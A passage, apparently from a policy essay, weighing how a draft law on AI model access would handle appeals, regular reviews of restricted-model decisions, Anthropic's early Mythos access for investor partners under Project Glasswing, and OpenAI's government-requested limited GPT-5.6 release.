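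For ordinary models, a quick appeal is the most important protection, because the customer may already have a business that depends on the model. For restricted models, regular reviews of all decisions would probably protect applicants better than quick appeals. In a single case, a reviewer will hesitate to overrule a developer that warns of a cyberattack, but reviewers can be more confident about a pattern across hundreds of applicants. Appeals and regular reviews both need published criteria for judging the decisions.

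Project Glasswing would have been a good test of the draft law. Its first partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which had all invested in Anthropic, so Anthropic would have had to justify giving them early access to Mythos. It had a strong reason, since a flaw in their software could affect a very large number of people. A reviewer would still want to know whether similarly important software makers that had not invested in Anthropic got access just as early.

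The draft would not have protected customers from the US government's directive of June 12, because it lets developers obey the law. When OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, officials had requested the limit but not ordered it, so the draft might have required OpenAI to show that its choice of about 20 partners was reasonable. A developer facing such a request would therefore have a reason to ask officials for a written order, which customers could read and perhaps challenge in court.
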